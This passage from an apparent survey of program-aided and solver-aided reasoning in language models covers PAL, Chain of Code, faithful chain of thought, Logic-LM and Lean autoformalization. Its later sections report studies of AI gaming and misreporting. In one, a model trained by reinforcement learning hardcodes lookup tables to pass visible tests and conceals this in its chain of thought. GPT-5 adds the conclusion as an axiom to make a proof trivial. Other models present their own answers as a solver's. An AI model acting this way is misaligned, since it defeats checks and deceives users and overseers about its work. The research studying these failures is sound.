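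One obstacle was the fixed set of modules. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) notes that VisProg needs a new module for every new type of question, and describes a system that calls a few general image operations instead. According to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026), other researchers let a multimodal model write its own Python tools for each question. That paper objects that such code can be hard to relate to the picture because it hides coordinates in variables and loops. It prefers drawings in SVG, a text format that states each shape's position.

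Unlike GPT-3, a multimodal model can see without the program. The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) praises generated code as a "transparent and verifiable reasoning trace", but treats its dependence on an external executor as its main limitation. The next stage it describes is a model that produces the intermediate images itself. A user could still look at those images, but would have no code linking one to the next, and no count of muffins and children to compare with the photograph.

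## Reasoning by writing a program and running it

ViperGPT's muffin program needed a vision model because Python cannot find muffins in a photograph. A school arithmetic problem is given in text and contains every number needed, so a plain Python interpreter can run the whole program. Everything after the model that writes the program is then a designed component. Two groups published this method in November 2022 as a way to get more answers right. In early 2023 a third group argued that the program also accurately explains how the answer was produced, because running it is what produced the answer.

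### Handing the arithmetic to Python

Gao and colleagues compared PAL, the system behind the bagel program, with chain of thought under nearly equal conditions. They took the example questions from earlier chain-of-thought prompts, rewrote the worked solutions as programs, and gave both kinds of prompt to the same model, OpenAI's Codex. The main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems with 1,319 test questions. They also made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits.

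| What Codex wrote | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program for Python to run | 72.0% | 61.2% |

These are the figures in the paper's table. Its running text gives 20.1% and 61.5% for the last two methods on GSM-Hard.

Large numbers reduced the accuracy of chain of thought by about two thirds and that of the programs by about a seventh. Gao and colleagues compared 25 chains for original questions with the chains for their large-number versions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, so they attributed most of the failures to arithmetic. For example, one question asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount. When the bag was marked 140 dollars, the model wrote that the buyer pays 95% of the price, or 133 dollars. When it was marked 3,921,772.0722 dollars, the model again wrote that the buyer pays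 95%, but its answer was wrong by almost 5,000 dollars.

Gao and colleagues took most of GSM-Hard's answer key from PAL's programs, so it isn't a neutral test. A program that got the original question right by luck would have put a wrong answer into the key, and PAL could then have matched it. Gao and colleagues checked 25 of the programs and found all of them correct. Some questions also stopped making sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars in total, 9,318,738 of them red, so the right answer is a negative number of yellow cars.

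Most of the gain came from the interpreter. When the model wrote a program and worked out the result itself instead of running it, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K, hardly more than when it answered directly. Gao and colleagues also report that adding a calculator to chain of thought, as earlier researchers had done, improved Codex by 2.3 points, while PAL improved it by 6.4.

Using single-letter variable names in the examples lowered PAL's score from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought. Adding explanatory comments raised it to 69.0%.

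PAL also did well on questions that involve keeping track of things. One task describes a row of objects on a table and asks questions such as what colour the object directly to the right of the stress ball is. The program puts the objects in a list, finds the position of the stress ball and looks up the next item. PAL scored 95.1%, against 86.3% for chain of thought, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% as the row grew longer, while that of chain of thought became erratic. Gao and colleagues noticed that the model wrote `objects[-1]` for the rightmost object every time, whereas in prose it needed a different phrase for each length of row ("the third item", "the fifth item").

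The method needs a model that can write code. An early OpenAI text model, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of GSM8K by chain of thought and 8.6% with programs. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 46.9% by chain of thought and 65.8% with programs. Taking the most common answer from 40 attempts also reduces the advantage of programs, with chain of thought reaching 78.0% and PAL 80.4%.

### Equations, loops and comments

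Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) arrived at almost the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, but gave more attention to what a language model cannot do in prose. Their example of repetition is a sum that takes 50 steps. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets all 50 right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A program can compute the sum in a loop of a few lines without these errors. For equations, the program declares an unknown such as `interest_rate` and calls SymPy, a Python algebra library, which can solve a cubic that the model could not.

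Codex averaged 68.9% with programs and 56.7% with chain of thought across four sets of word problems and three of financial questions. The difference was largest on FinQA (64.5% against 40.4%), a set of questions about financial reports, where the figures often run to millions. When Chen and colleagues added a calculator to chain of thought, scores improved only slightly. They attribute this to the rigid way the calculator's results replace those in the text.

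Chen and colleagues also tried the method without any examples, giving the model only an instruction to write a program. The model then sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments, the lines beginning with `#` that Python ignores. Since a program containing only comments computes nothing, they lowered the probability of the `#` token.

For AQuA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the model chooses the final answer after the program runs. In one problem, a program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. The answer options are clock times, so the system passes the number back to the model, which converts it and picks an option. The answer therefore depends on the model's conversion and choice as well as the program's result.

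### Lines that Python cannot run

Some questions contain steps that nobody knows how to program. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting the sarcastic remarks in a text. A model can write `count += is_sarcastic(sentence)`, but Python has no function that detects sarcasm, and writing one that handles every case is close to impossible.

Li and colleagues' system lets the model write lines that Python can't execute, and runs the program one line at a time. If Python can execute a line, it does, and the system records the new values of the variables. If Python reports an error, the language model gets the question, the earlier lines and the recorded values, and writes what the values should be after the line. Python then continues with those values. Li and colleagues call the model in this role an "LMulator".

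One of their examples is a relative of PAL's vegetable question. Someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and the question is how many fruits they have. The program lists all the objects with their quantities and goes through them in a loop:

```python
num_fruits = 0
for thing in objects:
    if is_fruit(thing):
        num_fruits += objects[thing]
```

Python runs the loop and the addition, and the model answers each call to `is_fruit`. The result is 7, which leaves out the pepper, though a botanist would count it as a fruit and get 8.

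Chain of Code scored 84% with a 2022 model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that researchers chose because language models did poorly on them. This was 12 points higher than chain of thought. With GPT-4, Chain of Code scored 91%. Li and colleagues found that the method needed both executors, Python and the model, to perform this well.

The drawback is that the executor again contains a trained part, as it did in the vision programs, but a reader can find each of the model's judgements in the record, including the one about the pepper.

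### Programs and reasoning models

All these scores come from models of 2022 and 2023, and with GPT-4 the advantage of programs over chain of thought had largely disappeared on easy questions. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Chen and colleagues measured 97.0% with chain of thought and 97.4% with programs. The advantage was still about 5 points on GSM8K (92.0% against 97.2%) and 16 on FinQA (58.2% against 74.0%).

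Developers have since concentrated on reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these models now dominate benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Many current systems also let the model run code while it reasons, as one of several tools. The system returns the result to the model, which then writes the answer, as in the example of the two trains.

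Researchers still build on the original method. *RM-PoT* (2025) has a model reformulate a mathematical problem before writing Python for it. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, has two models independently translate each problem into formal notation, which is then executed to get the reference answers. The 2022 comparisons are little evidence of how much a program would help a current reasoning model, since programs then helped mainly by making up for the model's weak arithmetic.

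### Faithful by construction

The argument about explanation has held up better than the scores. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In the paper's translation stage, a language model turns the question into a chain that mixes sub-questions in ordinary language with formal code. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver runs the code to produce the answer.

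The code is in Python for mathematics and can be in Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules, for questions that combine several facts. For family relations, a small solver applies rules such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson" until it derives, for example, that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson. Lyu and colleagues write that getting the answer by running the code "guarantees that the reasoning chain provides a faithful explanation of the final answer".

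In the notation used earlier, the claim is that the result *y* depends on the request *x* only through the artifact *a*. This gives two tests:

- Keep the program and change the question. The answer must stay the same.
- Keep the question and edit the program. The answer must become whatever the edited program computes, which anyone can find out by running it.

In one example from Gao and colleagues, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The program computes 5 + 2 × 3 and prints 11. If someone changes the question to 4 balls per can, Python still prints 11 until someone changes the 3 in the program to a 4, and then it prints 13.

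A chain of thought can fail both tests, because the model that writes the answer has access to the question as well as to the chain *c*, so that *y* = M(*x*, *c*). *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses a similar criterion for perfect step-by-step reasoning in a model: the answer must depend solely on the reasoning step, whatever the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put part of this as a formula,

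I(*x*; *y* | *c*) ≈ 0,

which means that someone who has read the chain learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. A program in a deterministic interpreter meets the condition exactly, with *a* in place of *c*. For a language model, researchers can only estimate such quantities, and the estimates can mislead. One of the measures that Jia and colleagues tried, for how far the answer depends on the chain, ranked two models in the opposite order to an independent check.

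The guarantee holds only if nothing after the program has access to the question. PAL meets this condition. Program of Thoughts does not meet it on AQuA, because the model has the question in its context when it converts the trains' meeting time. Chain of Code doesn't either, because the model receives the question every time it simulates a line. Current systems that return the program's output to a reasoning model also fail the condition, so their final answer may differ from what the program printed.

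Faithful reasoning also isn't necessarily correct. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses logic solvers in the same way, claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The definition above doesn't require that condition, because a wrong program still faithfully explains the wrong answer it produces.

### Results and caveats

Lyu and colleagues tested their method on ten datasets. The figures here come from an early version of the paper, with Codex as the model:

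| Task | Chain of thought | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems (average of five sets) | 71.9% | 76.3% |
| Plans for a kitchen robot | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 80.8% |
| Judging whether statements about sport are plausible | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| StrategyQA, questions with hidden steps | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Family relations | 40.8% | 58.9% |

The final version's abstract gives a relative gain of 21.4% on family relations, about half the gain calculated from these figures, but still reports better results on nine of the ten datasets. As with PAL, the solver was essential for most tasks. When the model had to produce the answer itself after writing the chain, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K and 22.9 on dates. It rose by 2.9 points on the robot plans, where the answer is the list of steps already in the chain.

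StrategyQA is the exception. A typical question is whether Aristotle used a laptop. The model splits this into when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented, and whether the second date comes before the first. Only the comparison needs a solver. The dates come from the model's memory, and the solver would accept any dates it was given. Among the questions that chain of thought got right and their method got wrong, Lyu and colleagues found syntax errors in the Datalog code for 29%, probably because Codex's training data contained little Datalog. They add that the main difficulty of these questions is finding and connecting the right facts, which a solver does not help with.

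They also sorted 100 errors on GSM8K by cause. They picked a varied sample and not a random one, so the counts only roughly indicate how common each cause is:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong sub-question | 49 |
| Right sub-question, wrong code | 24 |
| Misreading of the problem | 12 |
| Text that broke off, usually after repeating itself | 7 |
| Wrong answer in the dataset | 5 |
| Missing sub-question | 3 |

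Errors from misreading the problem are the hardest to repair. In one problem, Martin loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gains 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts, and the question is how far apart his weights would be after five weeks. The difference is 3 pounds a week, or 15 pounds in all. The model's code did not give the loss and the gain opposite signs. A program that subtracts 1.25 from 1.75 and multiplies by five would print 2.5, and its code would accurately show how it calculated that wrong answer.

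Lyu and colleagues are more hopeful about the 49 wrong sub-questions. They suggest that a user who cannot program could read and correct them, since they are in plain English, but they did not test this with users. Python ignores the sub-questions because they are comments, so the guarantee of faithfulness covers only the code. In the 24 cases in the second row of the table, a correct comment stood above code that did something else or did not work, and a user who read only the comments would have approved those programs.

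In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write a prose explanation followed by a structured claim that software could check. In the code experiments, the claims were correct, but the fluent prose described unrelated algorithms.

The main limit, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the translation stage is "still opaque". Young adds that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where nobody can translate the question into symbols.

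### A program that prints a constant

The definition of faithfulness puts no lower limit on how much a program must contain. Gao and colleagues unintentionally measured what this means. One of their example problems is about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. The model can write the solution at three levels of detail:

| What the model writes | Solved on GSM8K |
|---|---|
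| Named quantities, added step by step | 72.0% |
| One expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2` | 47.8% |
| The answer alone, 9 | 19.7% |

The third row is the score when the model answers immediately. A model that answers this way could also write the program `print(9)`, which passes both tests of faithfulness because it prints 9 whatever the question is and prints 10 if someone changes the 9 to a 10. But the program contains none of the reasoning, which all took place inside the model.

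In 2022, Codex was much more accurate when its programs wrote out the steps, which was a reason to write them out. That reason is weaker for a model that can do the calculation without help. A reasoning model might find the answer in its chain of thought and then write a program that merely prints it, which would be just as accurate but add nothing to the chain of thought.

PAL's vegetable program lies somewhere between these extremes. It contains the sum and the items the model chose to count, but not how the model chose them. The chair, the tables and the fridges appear only in a comment, as items the program does not count. If the model had overlooked the onions, they would not appear in the program at all, and a reader would have to check the question to notice. The program for the fruit question in Chain of Code shows more. It lists every object, including the violin, and has a separate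 line for the judgement. The system records the outcome for each object, so a reader can see that the model rejected the pepper, but not why it did so.

In both programs, a person can check the judgement without knowing what caused it, because potatoes and peppers are familiar and the question is short. This is an advantage over a bare number, but it depends on how much of the work the model has put into the program, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *RM-PoT* goes too far in claiming that generated code clearly shows the model's reasoning process. The code shows the process that produced the answer, which may be only the last part of the model's reasoning.

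### How chains of thought mislead

A chain of thought may contain many plausible steps that had little to do with the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require four things of a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, no important cause may be missing, and the reasoning should normally be sound. The explanation doesn't have to describe every internal computation.

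Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought shows what led to an answer by adding something to the prompt that should influence the model, then checking whether the chain mentions it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the correct option in a multiple-choice prompt was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even to wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains gave other reasons and never mentioned the position. In a later experiment, researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt. When the suggestion changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

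Young repeated that experiment with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the measurement is uncertain. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they still see any notable degree of it as dangerous because people rely on these chains. They used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers and estimate that 21.7% make claims that depend on the chain being a true account of the model's reasoning.

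Two of their other examples show what execution changes. In the first, a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction, and reaches the right answer of 30. The written steps did not produce that answer. If a program set the side to 16, Python would add 5, 12 and 16 and print 33. Running the steps prevents the model from silently correcting the error, so the result is a wrong answer, which a user can at least notice by checking it.

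In the second example, a trigonometry question came with the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, and an analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Running code does not prevent this, because a model could write a Python program in the same way, choosing lines that lead to the answer it already has. The reader could see exactly how the program gets to 4 but would see no sign of the hint.

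### Lookup tables

An experiment by Jia and colleagues allows a direct comparison between a chain of thought and a program written for the same task. They trained Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, to repair faulty programs. Each prompt contained a broken program and several visible tests, which are inputs with their expected outputs. The model wrote a chain of thought and then a repaired program, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing the visible tests. The researchers used other, hidden tests to check whether the repair worked.

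In one task, the program has to decide whether a small grid of symbols appears somewhere inside a larger one. The broken version reads the wrong rows and stops its search too early. After training, the model's answer had this form, where `CASE_1` stands for the complete input of the first visible test:

```python
def solve(lines):
    if lines == CASE_1:
        return 'Yes'
    if lines == CASE_2:
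        return 'No'
```

The real answer went on to cover all eight visible tests. It is a lookup table and does not search any grid. The example prompt included an instruction not to write the test inputs into the program as a lookup table, but the model had little reason to follow it because any program that passed earned the reward.

During training, the share of visible tests passed rose to almost 100%, while the share of hidden tests passed levelled off at about 32%. In its chain of thought for the grid problem, the model repeatedly wrote that the old program did not handle an empty or incomplete list, then recommended comparing parts of the grid and adding error handling. It never mentioned the test inputs. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often produced lookup tables and almost never disclosed them in its chain of thought. The 12-billion-parameter model behaved like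 the 4-billion-parameter one. The result, first found by simple pattern matching, held when a language model judged the chains by their meaning.

A related experiment added the line "A Stanford professor guessed" and a number to arithmetic questions. The number was correct three-quarters of the time. A small Gemma model learned to follow the guesses, even the wrong ones, and rarely mentioned them. There was no program to inspect, so the chain of thought was the only visible evidence of how the model reached its answers, and it was misleading.

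Jia and colleagues then changed the training to give the chain more influence on the answer. In one version, only the chain's tokens directly affected the weight updates. The model still wrote lookup tables, but now it usually wrote them in the chain as well. This made the shortcut easier to see, though the researchers say their methods do not always remove it. They studied fairly small models and a shortcut that is easy to recognise, so other cases may turn out differently.

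The shortcut was visible in the program under every form of training, because Python has only the program to work from, so a program that passes tests by using a table has to contain the table. The chain of thought did not have to mention the table, since the tests did not run the chain and the model could produce the same program whatever the chain contained. A subtler shortcut, such as a formula that happens to fit all eight tests, would be harder to spot but would still be in the code.

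An executed program therefore fully explains its result, but not why the model chose its steps. The lookup table, for example, does not show that the reward for passing visible tests led the model to write it. The explanation is also more useful for some programs than for others. The bagel program answers one question, and the model will write a new program for the next one, so reading it gives no idea of how the model will handle a different problem. The grid program is meant to handle any pair of grids, so someone who reads the lookup table can predict, without running it, that it will not search a ninth grid.

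## Handing problems to logic solvers and proof checkers

A Python program has to spell out the steps that lead to an answer. That suits arithmetic word problems but is awkward for a seating puzzle, which people solve by making assumptions, working through cases and ruling options out. *Logic-LM* (2023) therefore has a language model translate only the problem statement into a formal notation, and leaves the reasoning to a solver. The translation resembles the axioms and question that Cordell Green wrote by hand for his theorem prover, except that the model produces it from ordinary English. Researchers call this process autoformalization.

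### From question to verdict

In one of *Logic-LM*'s examples, the problem is to decide whether the Netflix show "Black Mirror" is popular. Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. She does not download "Black Mirror".

GPT-4 translated the premises into first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects, their properties and relations. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", ∃x "there is an x", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", → "if, then" and ↔ "if and only if".

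```
∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))
∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))
NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)
```

The theorem prover Prover9 then searches for a proof of `Popular(blackMirror)` or of its negation. If the show were popular, Karen would binge-watch it and therefore download it, which contradicts the third line. So the show is not popular, and a fixed rule turns this result into the answer "false". If neither the statement nor its negation followed from the premises, the answer would be "uncertain".

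The answer is correct, but GPT-4's second formula isn't quite right. It literally means that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show, so if she downloaded a podcast, the prover would conclude that the podcast is a Netflix show too. This error doesn't affect the answer about "Black Mirror".

*Logic-LM* uses four solvers. One handles simple chains of if-then rules, Prover9 handles first-order logic, another handles puzzles about order and position, and Microsoft's Z3 handles questions from the American law school admission test. If a solver reports an error, the system returns the model's formula to it with the error message and examples of common mistakes and their corrections, and the model tries again. If no version runs, the system falls back on the model's chain of thought.

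Other systems from the same year change parts of this design. LINC also uses Prover9, but has the model write several translations and takes the most common verdict. SatLM (satisfiability-aided language models) translates problems into constraints for a solver such as Z3, and *Logic-LM* borrowed SatLM's notation for the law school questions. LLM+P translates planning problems for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal.

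With GPT-4, *Logic-LM* scored higher than chain of thought on four of five sets of problems, including ordering puzzles (87.6% correct against 75.3%). It scored lower on PrOntoQA (83.2% against 98.8%), a set of machine-written questions that need only one if-then step after another. Its advantage grew with the number of inference steps, from 7.1% for questions that needed none to 39.4% for those that needed five.

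### Formulas that run and formulas that are right

Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, define two measures that separate the ways in which a translation can fail:

- The execution rate is the share of problems for which the system produces a formulation that the solver can run.
- The accuracy among executable formulations is the share of those problems that the system then answers correctly.

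*Logic-LM* reports both for GPT-4, before and after repair from error messages:

| Problems | Formulations that ran | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100%, no repair needed | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter (rules and facts) | 99.0%, unchanged by repair | 79.6% |
| Ordering puzzles | 100%, no repair needed | 87.6% |
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 79.9%, then 85.8% | 80.4%, then 79.9% |
| Law school test | 32.6%, then 39.8% | 60.0%, then 58.8% |

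Multiplying the two measures gives the accuracy of the solver route alone. On the law school test, this is 32.6% of 60.0%, or 19.6%. *Logic-LM*'s published score on that test is 43.0%, so more than half of its correct answers came from the chain-of-thought fallback, without a solver check.

The second measure matters more for control. The system can detect a formulation that does not run and then repair or report it, but a wrong formulation that runs gives no sign of the error.

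Error messages help only with the first kind of failure, because they can point to a missing bracket but not to a missing condition. In the table, repair made more formulations run but did not make them more accurate. When Ni and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 230 law school questions, two rounds of repair raised the execution rate from 87.8% to 97.4% and accuracy among executable formulations from 41.1% to 46.9%. When they allowed a third round, accuracy fell to 37.3%. They take this as a sign that extra repair does not make formulas more correct, but only six programs were still failing after two rounds, so chance probably explains most of the fall.

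*Logic-LM* makes faithful reasoning conditional on a correct formulation of the problem. The formulation must therefore translate the original problem accurately, and the solver does not check whether it does.

### A valid proof that a non-payer is admitted

Suppose a club has the rule "Every member who pays is admitted". Lee is a member who pays, and Dana is a member who does not. A correct translation is:

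```
∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → Admitted(x))
Member(lee) ∧ Pays(lee)
Member(dana) ∧ ¬Pays(dana)
```

From these lines, a prover can show that Lee is admitted. It cannot show whether Dana is admitted, because the rule does not cover members who do not pay, so the right verdict for her is "uncertain".

Now suppose the model leaves out the condition about paying and writes `∀x (Member(x) → Admitted(x))`. Since Dana is a member, the solver validly proves that Dana is admitted. The list still includes the fact that Dana does not pay, but no formula connects paying with admission, so there is no contradiction. The solver reports no error, the repair loop never starts, and the user reads that Dana is admitted.

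Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort such mistakes into types. Applied to the club's rule, the main ones have these effects:

| Mistake | What the model writes for the rule | Lee admitted? | Dana admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → Admitted(x))` | yes | uncertain |
| Wrong quantifier | `∃x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) ∧ Admitted(x))` | uncertain | uncertain |
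| Wrong scope | `(∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x))) → ∀x Admitted(x)` | uncertain | uncertain |
| Wrong direction | `∀x (Admitted(x) → Member(x) ∧ Pays(x))` | uncertain | no |
| Dropped condition | `∀x (Member(x) → Admitted(x))` | yes | yes |
| Dropped premise | nothing | uncertain | uncertain |
| Invented premise | the correct rule and `∀x (¬Pays(x) → ¬Admitted(x))` | yes | no |

The formula with the wrong scope means that if everybody is a paying member, everybody is admitted. Since Dana does not pay, nothing about who is admitted follows from it. Inconsistent names cause a similar problem. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver treats *like* and *likes* as unrelated predicates, so a rule about `Pays` would not apply to someone listed under `Pay`. If the premises contradict each other, every statement follows from them, and the prover can show both that Lee is admitted and that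 he is not.

Many of these mistakes only make the system look cautious. Three of them give a definite wrong answer about Dana, and two of those would go unnoticed if the only question were about Lee. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, identify this weakness in most of the field's tests, which compare verdicts rather than formulas. Accuracy among executable formulations has the same weakness, so it is an upper estimate of how often the translation is right.

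Comparing a formula with a reference formula is also difficult, since a sentence can have several good translations. For "Every student passed some exam", Brunello and colleagues give one formula that treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, and another that uses the single predicate `PassedSomeExam(x)`. Both are correct, but only the first can be used to answer questions about which exam someone passed. The reference formulas can also be wrong, as several groups have found in FOLIO, the expert-written set.

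### When the model also writes the proof

Unlike a solver, a proof checker such as Lean does not search for a proof. The model writes the axioms, the statement to be proved and the proof, and Lean checks that each step follows. People use Lean for mathematics and for proofs about programs. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that a successful check implies little about whether the translation into Lean is correct. For example, if a model translated the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers into the claim that there are infinitely many primes, Lean would accept a correct proof of the second claim, because it has no access to the English sentence. The paper also describes Lean code that silently sets a value to 0 when the number that should define it does not exist.

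A model that has to produce a proof might exploit this gap. Kim and colleagues use the term formalization gaming for any mistranslation that lets a proof pass when a faithful translation would not, whether or not the model intended it. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a second set, and ran every condition three times.

In the single-pass version, each model wrote everything at once. In some runs it chose its own answer. In others it had to prove a given answer or report failure, sometimes with a hint in the prompt that a literal translation might not be enough. Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of the outputs. The models mostly reported failure when they should have. In 64.5% of the FOLIO problems, the statement cannot be proved true, and when GPT-5 had to prove it true, it reported failure in 65.7% of cases, or 61.7% with the hint. When the models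 chose their own answers, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right.

Kim and colleagues also looked for problems where a model had proved both a statement and its opposite. Some of these cases came from faults in the data, such as a FOLIO story that states both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Without the faulty problems, at most four cases remained per condition on FOLIO, though DeepSeek-R1 had 11 out of 100 on the second set. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming, but they add that they could have missed unfaithful translations. Their judge was another language model, and when they checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they found it had missed six errors. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge accepted it.

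In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and the statement with a gap for the proof, then received this code and filled the gap. Kim and colleagues call the first-stage code locked, but the model had to return the complete file, and only an instruction in the prompt told it not to modify the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, usually after its first attempts at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove, which makes the proof trivial. Simple software found the added axioms by comparing the two files, and could have prevented them by inserting the new proof into the old file.

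DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms, and its errors were in the first stage. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs an unstated premise that a country that wins the most medals at the place where an event is held wins the most at that event. GPT-5 translated the stated premise correctly, could not finish the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" because it recognised that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its chain of thought that reading the premise as "at the last Olympics" would make the theorem trivial, then wrote it that way. Its two files matched, the judge found nothing wrong, and its answer, "true", agreed with the answer key.

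Separating translation and proof into two stages exposed GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. It also made the answers less accurate, with only 70% to 91% of the definite ones correct.

### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Unlike puzzles, contracts are not written so that the premises settle the question. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each model had to decide whether a clause entails a second statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral").

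The existing labels followed ordinary legal reading, so the researchers relabelled the examples by strict logic, under which a clause entails a statement only if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral". (The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but its table adds up to 500.) One clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer would probably infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Strictly, this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples and disagreed mostly over whether a clause entailed a statement or left it open.

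Each model translated the examples into logic. In one version, Z3 then computed the answer. In another, the model was prompted to run the solver on the formulas and give the result, but it produced the answer itself.

| Model | Model reads the English | Model reads the formulas | Z3 runs the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
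| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

For four of the models, using the solver scored lower than asking the model directly, although strict labels ought to favour a solver. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 48%. Invalid code caused part of the loss. DeepSeek's code was still invalid in 23.6% of cases after three repair attempts, and when it did run, the answers were right about 59% of the time.

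Z3 less often found an entailment where the label was "neutral" (with Claude, these errors fell from 20.3% to 3.9% of all examples), but it more often returned "neutral" where there was an entailment (with GPT-OSS, these errors rose from 6.5% to 18.1%). The solver cannot supply an assumption that the translation omits. Translations can also add assumptions, as when one model translated a clause about returning materials on request and produced axioms about permissions and about duties that survive the contract, none of which the clause contains.

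The column in which the models read the formulas looks best for three of the five, but the models presented some of its answers as the solver's when running the solver gave something else. Wang and colleagues, who call this scope laundering, found it in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS and 52.5% with Qwen, or 28.6% if cases with invalid code are left out. When a model tells a user that the solver confirms an answer, the user has only the model's claim as evidence, unless other software ran the solver and passed on its output directly.

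### Many drafts and one possible answer

Voting among several translations, as in LINC, helps when errors vary from one attempt to the next, but does little on hard problems. When Ni and colleagues imitated LINC's method with GPT-4o on the law school test, voting among 20 drafts got 44.6% right, compared with 38.2% for a single draft.

Their own method adds a filter. GPT-4 first writes 20 plans in ordinary language, each listing the people or things involved, the possible values and the constraints, and then writes a program from each plan. Z3 runs every program to find which answer options it allows. If a program allows none, its constraints contradict each other. If it allows several, it is probably missing a constraint. The system discards both kinds and takes a vote among the programs that allow exactly one option. Accuracy on the law school test was 78.4% with this filter and 45.1% without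 it.

The filter works because each exam question has exactly one right option, so the solver can check a program by counting the options it allows. This catches dropped constraints and contradictions when they change the number of possible answers, but misses a mistranslation that still leaves exactly one. It would also miss the error about Dana, since a prover returns exactly one of "true", "false" and "uncertain" for any consistent set of formulas. On ProofWriter, which has questions of this kind, the filter made no difference (98.3% with and without it). Even on the law school test, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer to about 14% of the questions and no answer to another 8%.

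Drafting and pruning uses about 125,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o. It may not improve the scores of strong recent models. Kimi-K2.5 got 95.7% with an ordinary chain of thought and 95.4% with drafting and pruning. When the method doesn't improve the score, the remaining reason to use a solver is that it leaves a program that a person can read and run.

### Translating back

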